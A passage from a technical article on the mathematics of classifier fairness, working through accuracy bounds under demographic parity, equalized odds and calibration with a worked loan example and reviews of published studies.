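The proof takes two steps. First, a group's error rate is at least the distance between its selection rate and its base rate, because each wrong prediction changes the number of positives by only one. Second, the distance between the two base rates is at most the sum of three distances: from the first group's base rate to its selection rate, from that selection rate to the second group's, and from the second group's selection rate to its base rate. Overall error weights the two error rates by group share, so it is at least the smaller share times their sum, which gives the formula above. Zhao and Gordon point out that the sum of the two error rates ignores group sizes, whereas overall error can be small even when a minority group has a high error rate. Under exact parity, it also follows that at least one group has an error rate of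 *d*/2 or more. In the loan data *d*/2 is 0.2, and only the middle policy in the table keeps both groups' error rates that low.

They show that the bound is tight using the extreme case in which label and group coincide. If labels are known, a synthetic classifier can meet the bound exactly for every pair of base rates and every gap from zero to *d* by changing predictions in only one group.

Real models are far from this frontier. Zhao and Gordon trained neural networks to predict high incomes in the Adult census data, where the base rate is 0.310 for men and 0.113 for women, and 32.7% of the people are women. With known labels, the best accuracy at a gap of zero would be 1 − 0.327 × 0.197, or about 0.936. Their ordinary network had an accuracy of 0.843 and a gap of 0.189. They then added an adversary, a second network trained to predict a person's sex from the first one's internal features,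 and trained the first network to make those predictions less accurate. At one setting, this cut the gap to 0.032 and lowered accuracy only to 0.834.

A perfect classifier would have to lose about 0.051 of accuracy for the same reduction in the gap, but this network lost only 0.009. The slope of the frontier therefore gives the required loss of accuracy only for classifiers that are already on the frontier. A model that already makes mistakes can narrow the gap partly by changing which mistakes it makes. At the strongest setting, the network's accuracy dropped to 0.799 while the gap barely moved, to 0.028, and no limit required that loss of accuracy.

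### Correlation, features and more than two groups

The formula also shows when correlation is a reliable guide to the accuracy lost under parity. With labels and groups both split evenly, the best accuracy at a gap of zero is 1 − ρ/2, so a higher correlation always means lower accuracy. Roh and colleagues claim this only for fixed group sizes and a fixed overall base rate. Without that restriction, data with a higher correlation can lose less accuracy. The data with 900 and 100 people have a correlation of about 0.25 and lose 0.04 of accuracy under exact parity, while the equal groups with base rates of 0.55 and 0.45 have a correlation of only 0.1 and lose 0.05.

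Roh and colleagues took the underlying idea from Menon and Williamson's *The cost of fairness in binary classification* (2018), which relates the trade-off to how closely the probability of a positive label lines up with the probability of belonging to a group. Their theory covers classifiers that work from features, and a synthetic classifier is the special case whose only features are the label and the group. The 2017 preprint, *The cost of fairness in classification*, shows that with finitely many combinations of features, finding the frontier is a linear program, which maximizes one weighted sum while keeping others within limits. It also shows that the loss of performance is a convex function of the fairness required, so each further step of the same size towards fairness reduces performance at least as much as the one before.

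In one of the preprint's examples, a single feature *x* determines the label, so the labels are effectively known. The feature is spread evenly between −1 and 1, the label is 1 when *x* is above 0, and the group is 1 when *x* is above a threshold *t*. At *t* = 0, label and group coincide, and the formula gives a best accuracy of 0.5 under exact parity. At *t* = 0.5, group 1 is a quarter of the population with a base rate of 1, group 0 has a base rate of 1/3, and the best accuracy rises to 1 − 0.25 × 2/3, or 0.83. Menon and Williamson find a straight-line trade-off at every threshold, which becomes a curve when they make the label uncertain given *x*. We should therefore expect a straight frontier when the labels are certain.

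The argument extends to three or more groups if all groups must have the same selection rate. Each group's smallest possible error rate is still the distance between that common rate and its own base rate, so the most accurate common rate is the median of the base rates, weighted by group size. For three groups of equal size with base rates of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, selecting half of each group gives the highest possible accuracy, 1 − (0.2 + 0 + 0.2)/3, or about 0.87.

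### Equalized odds, alone and together with demographic parity

Equalized odds does not limit accuracy in this way. A perfect classifier satisfies it, so when the labels are known, an accuracy of 1 is possible with no gap for any base rates. Introducing a gap lowers the best possible accuracy, because a classifier with an equalized odds gap of *g* has to get at least a share *g* of some cell wrong. The smallest cell in the loan data holds 15% of the people, so the best accuracy at a gap of exactly *g* is 1 − 0.15*g*. Roh and colleagues accept that correlation sets no limit for this criterion in theory, but report that trained models, which are never perfect, still did worse on it when the correlation was higher. Base rates alone cannot explain that result, so it must come from the information in the features or from the training.

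Requiring both criteria at once is much harsher than requiring either one. Suppose equalized odds holds exactly, with a true positive rate *t* and a false positive rate *f* in both groups. Each group's selection rate is then *b*₁*t* + (1 − *b*₁)*f* or *b*₀*t* + (1 − *b*₀)*f*, and subtracting one from the other gives

gap = *d* × (*t* − *f*)

If the base rates differ, the gap can be zero only when *t* = *f*. Such a classifier approves repayers and defaulters at the same rate, so its predictions are unrelated to repayment. It is most accurate when it gives everyone the more common label. In the loan data the labels split evenly, so its accuracy is 0.50.

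A small tolerance changes this a lot. If the selection rates, true positive rates and false positive rates may each differ by up to 0.05, the best possible accuracy is 0.615. One classifier that achieves it has these rates:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| False positive rate | 0.35 | 0.40 |
| Selection rate | 0.525 | 0.475 |

It uses up all three tolerances. Both error-rate differences favour group 0, which offsets part of the selection-rate gap that the base rates would otherwise produce. Solving the same linear program at other tolerances gives the whole frontier:

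| Largest difference allowed | Demographic parity only, correlation 0.4 | Both criteria, correlation 0.4 | Both criteria, correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 0.05 | 0.825 | 0.615 | 0.975 |
| 0.10 | 0.850 | 0.730 | 1.000 |
| 0.15 | 0.875 | 0.845 | 1.000 |
| 0.20 | 0.900 | 0.900 | 1.000 |

At correlation 0.4, the two frontiers meet at a tolerance of 1/6. Beyond that point, adding equalized odds to demographic parity does not reduce the maximum accuracy. The top row of the combined columns is the same for any nonzero correlation, but correlation changes how fast accuracy recovers once some tolerance is allowed.

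Roh and colleagues give a general inequality for this case, their Proposition 6. If a model's selection rates differ by at most ε across groups, and so do its true and false positive rates, then within each group

*d* × |true positive rate − false positive rate| ≤ 2ε

The inequality follows from the exact version. Letting the error rates differ between groups by up to ε changes the selection-rate gap by at most ε, and the gap may be another ε. In the example with a tolerance of 0.05, the true positive rate exceeds the false positive rate by 0.25 in both groups, and 0.4 × 0.25 = 0.10, which is exactly 2ε. So the inequality is as strong as possible at that tolerance, and it remains so for tolerances up to 1/6. Above 1/6, it is too loose. At a tolerance of 0.2, it allows a true positive rate of 1 and a false positive rate of 0, although no classifier that meets both criteria can be more than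 90% accurate.

### Fairness conditions as equations

Kim and colleagues turned this kind of calculation into a general tool, the FACT diagnostic. It works on the fairness-confusion tensor, with each of its eight counts divided by the size of the data set.

Most fairness criteria in their catalogue are linear in the eight numbers. Demographic parity, for example, becomes

*w*₀(TP₁ + FP₁) − *w*₁(TP₀ + FP₀) = 0

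with the counts as shares of everyone. Equalized odds takes two such equations, one per label. Predictive parity, which requires a positive prediction to be right equally often in both groups, is quadratic because it compares products:

TP₁ × FP₀ − TP₀ × FP₁ = 0

Linear conditions cut the set of possible classifiers with flat planes, leaving polygons and straight frontiers, while quadratic conditions leave curved surfaces.

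To find a trade-off, FACT minimizes the squared error rate plus a weight λ times the squared violations of the linear conditions. It searches over the eight numbers rather than a model's parameters. At λ = 0 only accuracy counts, and as λ grows the solution approaches exact fairness. In the resulting plots, the score for demographic parity is much smaller than the selection-rate gap, because the left side of the parity equation equals the gap times *w*₁*w*₀, and FACT squares that product. The first example classifier for the loan data has a gap of 0.36 but a FACT score of 0.0081.

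Kim and colleagues applied the method to Adult and to two synthetic data sets, one in which a feature determined the group and one in which they assigned groups at random. Demographic parity reduced accuracy much less on the random set, as expected from the formula. Equalized odds and demographic parity together reduced the best attainable accuracy by "over 60 percent" on both synthetic sets. That figure cannot be in percentage points, because always predicting the more common label meets both criteria and is right at least half the time. Adding further criteria, such as equal average scores among people with the same label, did not reduce accuracy further. This is true on any data set, because those criteria follow algebraically from equalized odds.

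Kim and colleagues take the large drop in accuracy on the random data as a sign of how conservative equalized odds is, but the table above suggests another reading. Random assignment leaves the two groups' base rates slightly different in a finite sample, and any difference forces *t* = *f* when both criteria must hold exactly. With groups of equal size and base rates of 0.505 and 0.495, the best accuracy is 0.50 under exact fairness and 0.9975 if differences of 0.005 are allowed. They do observe that the conflicts on the random data appear only at much smaller tolerances.

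Their interpretation of accuracy is also questionable. They measure the loss from the Bayes error, the error of the best classifier that the features permit, which they put at about 0.12 for Adult, but the calculation uses no features. Subtracting the loss from a real model's accuracy assumes that fairness reduces an imperfect classifier's accuracy as much as a perfect one's. In Zhao and Gordon's experiment, the imperfect classifier lost about a sixth as much. A version of FACT that starts from a given model's predictions avoids this assumption.

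### Which criteria can hold at the same time

The same equations can also be used to check whether a set of criteria is compatible, without searching for the best accuracy. Kim and colleagues do this for calibration within groups, which requires the share of people who really have label 1 to be the same in both groups, at *v*₁ among those predicted 1 and *v*₀ among those predicted 0. They prove that these two shares determine all eight numbers, and that a solution exists only if both base rates lie between *v*₀ and *v*₁.

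For the loan data with *v*₁ = 0.9 and *v*₀ = 0.2, the solution selects 71% of group 1 and 14% of group 0. Its accuracy is 0.843, and its true positive rates are 0.92 for group 1 and 0.43 for group 0. The gap in selection rates is 0.57, wider than the 0.4 of a perfect classifier. In general the gap equals *d*/(*v*₁ − *v*₀), so a calibrated classifier can satisfy demographic parity only if the base rates are equal.

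Defrance and De Bie (2023) examined the combinations of seven criteria: demographic parity, equal true positive rates, equal false positive rates, predictive parity, its counterpart for negative predictions, equal accuracy, and an equal ratio of false negatives to false positives. They call a combination possible if it leaves the entries of the confusion matrices some room to vary, for a whole range of unequal base rates. All 21 pairs are possible, but only five of the 35 triples are, and no set of four is. Seven of the pairs are not part of any possible triple, so with the five triples there are twelve possible combinations to which no other criterion can be added.

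A possible combination is not necessarily useful, however. One of the five triples is demographic parity, equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates, in which case *t* = *f* and accuracy in the loan data is fixed at 0.50. The solution of Defrance and De Bie contains the same restriction, but it passes their test because the common rate can still be anything from 0 to 1. If equal accuracy replaces demographic parity in that triple, the perfect classifier qualifies and accuracy can reach 1.

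A third triple combines equal true positive rates, predictive parity and the equal ratio of errors. In the loan data, a classifier satisfies all three if it approves 90% of repayers in each group, along with 70 defaulters in group 1 and 30 in group 0. Yet it approves 47% of group 1's defaulters and only 9% of group 0's, so the number of criteria a classifier meets is a poor guide to how much its rates differ between groups.

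### Working backwards from published statistics

The equations can also be used in reverse, to draw conclusions about an existing classifier from its selection rates. Sabato and Yom-Tov (2026), in *Bounding the Fairness of a Classifier Using Population-Level Statistics*, consider a health insurer that uses a secret method to flag people at risk of diabetes. An outsider knows only each state's population, its diabetes rate and the number of people the insurer flags there.

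The paper's introductory example has the same base rates as the loan data. Two regions are of equal size, and 30% of people in the first and 70% in the second are actually positive. The classifier selects 50% and 70% of them, respectively. The lowest possible error rate is 10%, and at that rate every error is a false positive in the first region, so the false positive rate is 2/7 there and zero in the second. If the classifier instead satisfies equalized odds, both regions have the same true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*. The selection-rate gap of 0.2 equals 0.4 × (*t* − *f*), so *t* − *f* is 0.5, and only *t* = 0.85 and *f* = 0.35 reproduce both selection rates. The error rate is then 25%, so an owner who claimed that the classifier satisfied equalized odds and was 80% accurate would contradict the published figures.

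Sabato and Yom-Tov define the unfairness of a partly fair classifier as the share of the population that it treats differently from a common baseline, choosing the baseline that makes this share smallest. In the version with 10% error, the best baseline has no false positives, and unfairness is also 10%. Error and unfairness are both shares of people, so it makes sense to combine them in a weighted sum. Their algorithm finds the smallest weighted sum that agrees with the published statistics, and changing the weights traces out a frontier for that classifier.

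They checked the bounds on more than 800 classifiers built from 1990 US census data, with the state where a person works as the group. The median lower bound on unfairness was 48% of the true value for linear classifiers and 23% for decision trees. They then applied the method to classifiers that predicted from Bing searches whether a user had a certain cancer, where nobody could check individual predictions. As a proportion of true cases, unfairness had to be at least 12% for breast cancer and 35% for stomach cancer. If the thyroid cancer classifier's unfairness was no more than 18%, its error had to be at least 35%. They judged the lung cancer classifier the most promising for a future study, and many of the others certain to do poorly on both error and unfairness.

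The method works best with many groups, because each one adds an equation that a fair classifier has to satisfy with the same two rates. Sabato and Yom-Tov warn that with only two groups, the bounds remain valid but can be very loose. In the loan data, the first example classifier, with true positive rates of 0.9 and 0.6, selects 75% of group 1 and 39% of group 0. Under equalized odds, those selection rates would require a true positive rate of 1.02, so an outsider could prove that the classifier is unfair. If it approved ten fewer people in group 1, the required true and false positive rates would be 0.985 and 0.135, and the published numbers would be consistent with perfect equalized odds, even though the classifier's actual true positive rates could still differ by almost 0.3 between the groups.

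## Counting every possible outcome

A finite data set allows only finitely many outcomes, so a computer can list every possible confusion matrix and score each one, with no random draws. In the loan data, the number of approvals in each cell can range from zero to the size of the cell. That gives 351 × 151 × 151 × 351 outcomes, or about 2.8 billion.

The full list has the same density of points as the simulation with uniform probabilities. If a cell's probability is drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, and the simulator then draws predictions for the *m* people in that cell, every count from 0 to *m* is equally likely. Highly accurate outcomes are therefore as rare in the full list as in the simulation, and about 0.16% of the 2.8 billion outcomes listed exceed 90% accuracy.

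Brzezinski, Stachowiak and colleagues (2024), in *Properties of fairness measures in the context of varying class imbalance*, let the data vary too. They fix only the number of people, *n*, and list every way of dividing them among the eight entries of two confusion matrices, the same eight counts that Kim and colleagues use. The number of ways is

C(*n* + 7, 7) = (*n* + 7)! / (7! × *n*!)

because each division corresponds to a row of *n* people with seven dividers placed among them. Brzezinski and colleagues chose *n* = 56, which is divisible by eight and which a computer with 32 GB of memory could handle. It gave 553,270,671 matrices and took 82 minutes. For 1,000 people there would be about 2 × 10¹⁷ matrices, and the same computer would need more than 57,000 years.

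### How the fairness measures behave

They scored each matrix on six differences between the two groups: in selection rate, accuracy, true positive rate, false positive rate, the share of positive predictions that are right, and the share of negative predictions that are right. They then compared the distributions of these scores as the share of people with label 1 varied from 1/28 to 27/28, and as one group's share of the population varied over the same range.

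The selection-rate gap and the accuracy gap were the most stable. They took many different values whatever the proportions, their chance of being exactly zero hardly changed, and they were undefined only when one group was empty. The true positive rate gap was less stable when few people had label 1. With two groups of 28 people and 28 positive labels in total, this gap is exactly zero in 2.2% of the matrices and undefined in 0.2%. With only two positive labels, it is zero in 20%, undefined in 60%, and 1 or −1 in the rest. An auditor with so few positives could easily measure perfect fairness by chance. The false positive rate gap has the same problem when few people have label 0. Brzezinski and colleagues found the two measures based on the correctness of predictions the least stable, and lopsided when the groups differed in size.

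They conclude that the selection-rate and accuracy gaps are the most reliable measures for imbalanced data. Reliability is a good reason to trust a measure's values, but a poor reason to choose it as a definition of fairness. Across all possible confusion matrices, the two gaps have the same distribution because swapping the false positives and true negatives in every matrix turns one measure into the other. They can still differ greatly on a real classifier. For example, a perfect classifier for the loan data has an accuracy gap of 0 and a selection-rate gap of 0.4.

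Briscoe, Kepler and colleagues (2025), in *Algorithmic Accountability in Small Data*, counted the undefined cases for a single group. A group of *n* people has C(*n* + 3, 3) possible matrices, and *n* + 1 of them leave the true positive rate undefined because nobody has label 1. For ten people, that is 11 of 286 matrices. How a formula is written can affect the number of undefined cases more than the choice of measure does. The F1 score, which combines precision (the share of positive predictions that are right) with the true positive rate, is undefined in 66 of the 286 matrices in its original form, but in only one after the formula is simplified.

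Brzezinski and colleagues warn that a total of 56 people may exaggerate how often perfect fairness and undefined values occur, and it does. For example, if both groups have 28 people and the labels can be anything, 4.0% of matrices have exactly equal selection rates, but with 500 people in each group only 0.24% do. They also say that treating every matrix as equally likely is a strong assumption, since few people would use a classifier that does worse than always predicting the more common label. They keep the assumption because standards for a good classifier vary between applications, and because a model can temporarily become very inaccurate when the data change.

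### Perfect parity at any accuracy

Brzezinski and colleagues also plotted each fairness measure against accuracy as a heatmap, and found that perfect fairness is possible at every level of accuracy. This is consistent with the accuracy ceiling of 0.80 under demographic parity for the loan data, because the heatmaps combine matrices with all possible base rates, including equal ones. As Defrance and De Bie point out in *Maximal Fairness* (2023), when base rates are equal, the two groups' matrices can be identical, which satisfies any combination of these measures.

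With two groups of 28 people, 841 matrices are perfectly accurate, one for each pair of base rates. Of these, only the 29 with equal base rates also have equal selection rates. At an accuracy of 0.9, selection rates can be equal only if the base rates differ by 0.2 or less. If the base rates are fixed at 0.25 and 0.75, only 30,976 matrices remain, and none with equal selection rates has an accuracy above 0.75.

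Brzezinski and colleagues add that a trade-off often appears in data sets with particular proportions. But their count doesn't fix the difference in base rates, which sets the ceiling. Even with 28 positive labels and two groups of 28, the positive labels can be split evenly or all belong to one group. A heatmap meant to show what is possible on a given data set has to fix the number of positive and negative labels in each group.

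### The impossibility theorem

Counting has also played a part in the debate about whether a classifier can satisfy several fairness criteria at once. Matsui Smola and Smola (2026), in *The Pokémon Theorem*, trace the modern debate to a 2016 dispute over COMPAS, a score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, Black defendants were labelled high risk nearly twice as often as white defendants. The developer, Northpointe, replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate in both groups. In 2017 Chouldechova, and separately Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, showed that when base rates differ between groups, the two kinds of equality can hold together only in special cases.

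For yes-or-no predictions, the proof takes one equation. With base rate *b*, true positive rate *t*, false positive rate *f* and precision *v*, the definition of precision rearranges to

*f* = *b*/(1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × *t*

If two groups have the same *t* and *v* but different base rates, the equation gives them different false positive rates. In the loan data, if both groups have a true positive rate of 0.9 and a precision of 0.75, the false positive rate must be 0.70 in group 1 and 0.13 in group 0.

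The three rates in the theorem can be equal if base rates are equal or, as Matsui Smola and Smola state, if the classifier has no true positives or no false positives. Accounts of the theorem usually give the second exception less exactly, as perfect prediction. A lender that approves 60% of repayers in each group and no defaulters meets all three criteria exactly, with an accuracy of 0.80.

The version by Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan concerns scores between 0 and 1. Suppose a score is calibrated in each group, and people with the same label have the same average score in every group. If base rates differ, the score must be perfect. Matsui Smola and Smola also prove an approximate form. If those averages may differ by up to ε, and the base rates differ by *d*, a calibrated score's average distance from the true label is at most ε/*d* in each group. For the loan data and ε = 0.05,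 the bound is 0.125, so the score must be very accurate. With a base-rate difference of 0.1, the bound is 0.5, which even a constant score equal to the group's base rate satisfies. The theorem is therefore restrictive only when the difference in base rates is large compared with the tolerance.

### How much a margin allows

Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2022), in *The Possibility of Fairness*, argue that practitioners rarely need exact equality. An imperfect classifier can indeed satisfy all three criteria to within 0.05 on the loan data:

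| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Repayers approved | 315 of 350 | 141 of 150 |
| Defaulters approved | 12 of 150 | 12 of 350 |
| True positive rate | 0.90 | 0.94 |
| False positive rate | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Precision | 0.96 | 0.92 |

Its accuracy is 0.932.

To measure how much room a margin leaves, Bell and colleagues plot one group's false positive rate against its false negative rate (the share of people with label 1 who are predicted 0). They ask what share of this square is feasible, meaning that the other group can have false positive, false negative and accuracy rates within a margin γ of the first group's. Their answer is

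feasible share = 4γ/*d* − 4γ²/*d*²

If two groups have the same false negative and false positive rates but base rates that differ by *d*, their overall errors differ by *d* times the difference between those two rates. Letting the two rates vary between groups within their margins can offset at most γ of this gap, and the margin on accuracy allows another γ. The false negative and false positive rates may therefore differ by at most 2γ/*d*, which leaves a band along the diagonal of the square. With base rates of 0.3 and 0.5 and a margin of 0.05, the limit is 0.5 and the band covers 0.75 of the square. For the loan data, where *d* is 0.4, the band covers about 0.44 of the square at the same margin.

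The formula works only for margins up to *d*/2, where the band fills the whole square. Above that, the share it gives falls, reaching zero at γ = *d*, although a larger margin cannot reduce the feasible share. A more important limitation is that the formula uses accuracy in place of precision, and equal accuracy is compatible with equal error rates at any base rates. For example, a classifier with error rates of 0.2 in every cell satisfies all three conditions exactly. So 0.75 measures how much is feasible under milder criteria than those in the impossibility theorem. The square also includes useless classifiers, such as one that flips a fair coin for everyone.

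Bell and colleagues found no such formula for precision, so they used a constraint program, software that lists every solution to a set of equations. They limited each rate to hundredths and counted the combinations that satisfied the precision equation in both groups. For base rates from 0.01 to 0.99, they found 3,640 solutions with no margin, all at equal base rates, and 199,314 with a margin of 0.1.

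They acknowledge that the totals depend on the grid but treat comparisons between totals as informative. Some of these comparisons also depend on the grid, because the program counts a combination only if the equation holds exactly in hundredths. At a base rate of 0.3, a true positive rate of 0.9 and a precision of 0.75 require a false positive rate of 0.12857…, so the program omits that combination, though a classifier could come arbitrarily close to it. Whole-number solutions are common at a base rate of 0.5, where *b*/(1 − *b*) is 1, but rare at 0.47, where it is 47/53, because both numbers are prime.

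This favours base rates near 0.5, where Bell and colleagues report the most solutions. The equation also contributes to the pattern, independently of the grid, because it depends on the odds *b*/(1 − *b*), which differ by a factor of 1.5 between base rates of 0.4 and 0.5, but by 2.25 between 0.1 and 0.2.

### Existence tests on real data

Bell and colleagues then looked for fair sets of predictions in five real data sets: Ukrainian school exams, Portuguese students' results, Taiwanese loans, Bangladeshi diabetes screening and US census records. For a given number of people to select, *k*, an integer program used the true labels to choose them. It maximized precision up to a cap of 70%. Each group's false positive rate, false negative rate and precision had to be between 0.8 and 1.2 times those of a reference group. The researchers used ratios because an absolute margin of 0.05 would treat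 false positive rates of 0.002 and 0.04 as equal.

The 16 outcomes and various ways of grouping people made 32 cases. In 15, every selection size they tried was workable. In 14 only some sizes were, and in three none was. A selection of the results:

| Outcome and groups | Base rates (%) | Workable *k* (% of people) |
|---|---|---|
| Maths exam, by sex | 30.9 and 31.3 | all |
| Income, by sex | 35.8 and 47.1 | all |
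| Maths exam, rural and urban | 39.9 and 28.1 | 5–90 |
| Travel time, by race | 48.5 to 69.2 | 5–55 |
| Ukrainian exam, rural and urban | 10.4 and 6.3 | 5–20 |
| Diabetes, by sex | 90.1 and 44.8 | 5–10 |
| Ukrainian exam, by sex | 4.3 and 10.7 | none |
| German exam, rural and urban | 27.0 and 8.6 | none |
| Loan default, by education | 10.5 to 25.4 | none |

Grouping people by race and sex, rather than by race alone, can widen the differences in base rates. For income, the largest difference rose from 19.6 to 29.6 percentage points, and the workable range shrank from 5–50% to 5–35%.

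The diabetes result is surprising because selections of 5–10% are workable despite a difference of 45 points. Bell and colleagues suggest that small selections help because a calibrated classifier is more precise when it selects fewer people. But this experiment capped precision at 70% for every selection size, and raising the cap to 85% left the range unchanged in 25 of the 32 cases.

A likelier explanation is that the limit on false negative rates constrains little when very few people are selected. Suppose the lender approves only 50 people: 12 repayers and 5 defaulters in group 1, and 23 repayers and 10 defaulters in group 0. Precision is about 0.7 in both groups, the false positive rates are 0.033 and 0.029, and the false negative rates are 0.97 and 0.85. All three ratios between the groups are within the limits, but repayers in group 0 are four and a half times as likely to be approved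 as repayers in group 1.

Matsui Smola and Smola prove that if two groups' data differ, a classifier can satisfy every criterion on a finite checklist and still violate another criterion of the same mathematical type. The existence tests show that three chosen ratios can often be close even when base rates differ greatly, but a classifier with close ratios may still treat the groups differently.

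### From a set of predictions to a model

Bell and colleagues conclude that wherever such a set exists, a model that selects it exists too, because a function could use "the index of each element to map to an outcome". It would look up each person's row number in a list of answers. The argument is correct for the rows in the table, and it makes their test equivalent to a synthetic classifier with known labels. But the list depends on the true labels and has no row for a new applicant.

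Jiang and Dobriban (2025), in *Fair Classification by Direct Intervention on Operating Characteristics*, object that the argument assumes classifiers can produce "an arbitrary assignment of labels to the test set". For example, suppose a lender knows only each applicant's group. Any rule it uses approves repayers and defaulters in the same group at the same rate, so precision equals the group's base rate, 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 0. No model limited to this information can equalize precision while approving people in both groups, even though the count of possible outcomes includes the set of predictions with 93.2% accuracy.

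Their experiments show a similar limit with realistic features. Besides their own method of adjusting a trained model's predictions, they tested an "oracle" that finds the best adjustment using the test data itself. On US census income data with five groups, they required the true positive rate, the precision and the share of negative predictions that are wrong to each differ by no more than 0.10 between groups. The unadjusted model's accuracy was 0.78, and the oracle's was 0.57. A perfect classifier meets all three criteria whatever the base rates, so base rates alone cannot explain this loss.

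In another test they required demographic parity, equal true positive and false positive rates, and equal precision, all to within 0.05. The oracle's accuracy fell from 0.68 to 0.62 on COMPAS and from 0.79 to 0.69 on the income data. This result is weaker evidence against Bell and colleagues, who did not require demographic parity.

Bell and colleagues show that the labels and tolerances often allow all three criteria to be met together. Jiang and Dobriban show that a particular trained model's scores can make it impossible to do so accurately. Their oracle can only adjust one neural network's scores, so a better model might still succeed. Bell and colleagues' integer program is given the true labels, so it does not measure a practical trade-off. Neither result justifies the broader reading in *Embracing Contradiction* (Dai and Xiao, 2025), which cites Bell and colleagues as showing that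 impossibility results often overstate practical trade-offs.

### What the density of points means

As with random draws, a crowded part of the plot is not necessarily where models end up, because the crowding depends on what the researcher chose to count. For the same 56 people, the share of outcomes with more than 90% accuracy could be any of these:

| What is counted | Share above 90% accuracy |
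|---|---|
| Every matrix equally, treating everyone as one group | 3.5% |
| Every matrix equally, with two groups | 0.6% |
| Outcomes of flipping a fair coin for each person | about 6 in 100 billion |
| Outcomes of a model that is right 85% of the time | 14% |

The predictions are the same in the first two rows. Dividing people into groups creates more distinct matrices, and it adds far more of them at moderate accuracies than at high ones.

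Briscoe and colleagues describe the weighting behind the last two rows. They use the multinomial distribution to calculate how often each matrix would occur, given the probabilities that a particular classifier produces a true positive, false negative, false positive or true negative. This method suits questions about sampling noise, but it requires an estimate of the classifier's actual performance, which a count over all matrices does not need.

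In *Facets of Disparate Impact*, Briscoe and Gebremedhin (2024) propose a fairness index that subtracts each group's base rate from its selection rate and compares the results. They derive a threshold of ±0.3 from the index's standard deviation over all confusion matrices, weighted equally, and stress that the threshold should be lower when classifiers are better than a uniform spread of matrices would suggest. If two groups of 100 each average 5% false positives and 5% false negatives, the index has a standard deviation of about 0.045, so a threshold of 0.3 would miss differences far too large to be due to chance.

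Bell and colleagues leave open whether a large number of feasible models makes one easier to find. Their count cannot settle this, because a learning algorithm does not pick matrices at random. It searches for low error using the features it has, so it may repeatedly reach a region that contains almost none of the counted matrices, or never reach a region that contains many. Empty regions are more informative, because if a complete list for fixed cell sizes has no outcome with a given accuracy and gap, no model can produce one on that data, however the researcher weights the other outcomes.

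## What remains when predictions must come from features

A synthetic classifier's predictions depend on the true label, which a lender doesn't know. The lender sees features such as income, age and credit history, which help predict repayment but rarely make it certain. Two applicants with the same features get the same chance of approval, even if one will repay and the other will default. A model that approves more repayers therefore usually approves more defaulters too, so only some pairs of true and false positive rates are possible.

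### The ROC curve

Suppose a model sorts applicants into four levels, from A (safest) to D, and the levels have the same distribution in both groups of the loan data. The last two columns show the rates if the lender approves that level and every safer level.

| Level | Share of repayers | Share of defaulters | True positive rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
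| B | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.50 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots these pairs, with the false positive rate on the horizontal axis and the true positive rate on the vertical axis. It starts at (0, 0), where the lender approves nobody, and ends at (1, 1), where it approves everyone. The lender can reach any point on the straight line between two neighbouring pairs by tossing a weighted coin for applicants at one level. On the diagonal, repayers and defaulters have the same chance of approval. Reversing every decision of a rule above the diagonal gives a rule below it, so the reachable region is the area between the curve and its mirror image.

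With known labels, each group can have any pair of rates in the unit square, but with this score the reachable region covers only 0.72 of the square. In general, the region's area is 2 × AUC − 1, where AUC, the area under the ROC curve, measures how well a score separates the two labels. Both groups face the same restriction, so the lender could match about 52% (0.72²) of the synthetic classifiers that uniform draws produce, and none with an accuracy above 0.815.

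### Derived predictors

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016), which proposed equalized odds, takes a trained model as given and works out which error rates its output can still produce. The paper's derived predictor may use only the model's output, the person's group and random numbers. It needs labelled data only when it is being built.

If the model's output is a yes or a no, a derived predictor has four settings, namely the probability of approval after a yes and after a no, in each group. It is a synthetic classifier with the model's prediction in place of the true label. Let *T* and *F* be the model's true and false positive rates in one group, and let *a* and *c* be the chances of approval after a yes and after a no. The new rates in that group are

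true positive rate = *aT* + *c*(1 − *T*)

false positive rate = *aF* + *c*(1 − *F*)

Setting *a* and *c* to 0 or 1 gives the four corners of a parallelogram, and other values fill it in. Its area is *T* − *F*, which is 1 for a perfect model. The derived predictor can then do everything a synthetic classifier can.

Equalized odds requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates, so that pair of rates must lie in both groups' achievable regions. A linear program finds the best such pair. If the model outputs a score instead of a binary prediction, each group's region is the area under its ROC curve rather than a parallelogram. The best true positive rate at each false positive rate is then the lower of the two groups' curves, so the worst-served group determines the performance of the whole classifier, as Hardt and colleagues note.

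### Demographic parity with an imperfect prediction

Suppose the lender has only a yes-or-no recommendation, with a true positive rate of 0.8 and a false positive rate of 0.2 in both groups. (Recommending levels A and B of the score above would produce it.) On the loan data it works out as follows:

| | Group 1 | Group 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended, will repay | 280 | 120 |
| Recommended, will default | 30 | 70 |
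| Not recommended, will repay | 70 | 30 |
| Not recommended, will default | 120 | 280 |

Following the recommendation gives an accuracy of 0.80 and satisfies equalized odds. The selection rates are 0.62 and 0.38, a gap of 0.24. The lender can close the gap by rejecting 120 of the 310 recommended people in group 1, but it can't tell which of them will default, so it has to choose at random. This rejects about 108 repayers and 12 defaulters, and the number of correct decisions drops from 800 to about 703. Approving people in group 0 who were not recommended would lower accuracy by exactly the same amount. The best accuracy under exact demographic parity is about 0.70, compared with 0.80 when the labels are known.

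Parity lowers the lender's accuracy by 0.10 here, half as much as it lowers a perfect classifier's, because the gap is smaller to begin with and about one in ten of the changed decisions turns out to be right. The low final accuracy comes mostly from errors already in the recommendation.

In this calculation, the lender can treat the groups differently. If it must apply the same *a* and *c* to everyone, equalized odds holds automatically, and adding exact parity lowers accuracy to 0.50, as it does with known labels. A lender with more features could partly avoid this loss of accuracy, because some of them would carry information about the group.

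### Equalized odds with unequal accuracy

Now suppose the recommendation is less accurate in group 0, with a true positive rate of 0.7 and a false positive rate of 0.3. Group 1 keeps its rates of 0.8 and 0.2. Following the recommendation gives correct predictions for 400 people in group 1 and 350 in group 0, an overall accuracy of 0.75.

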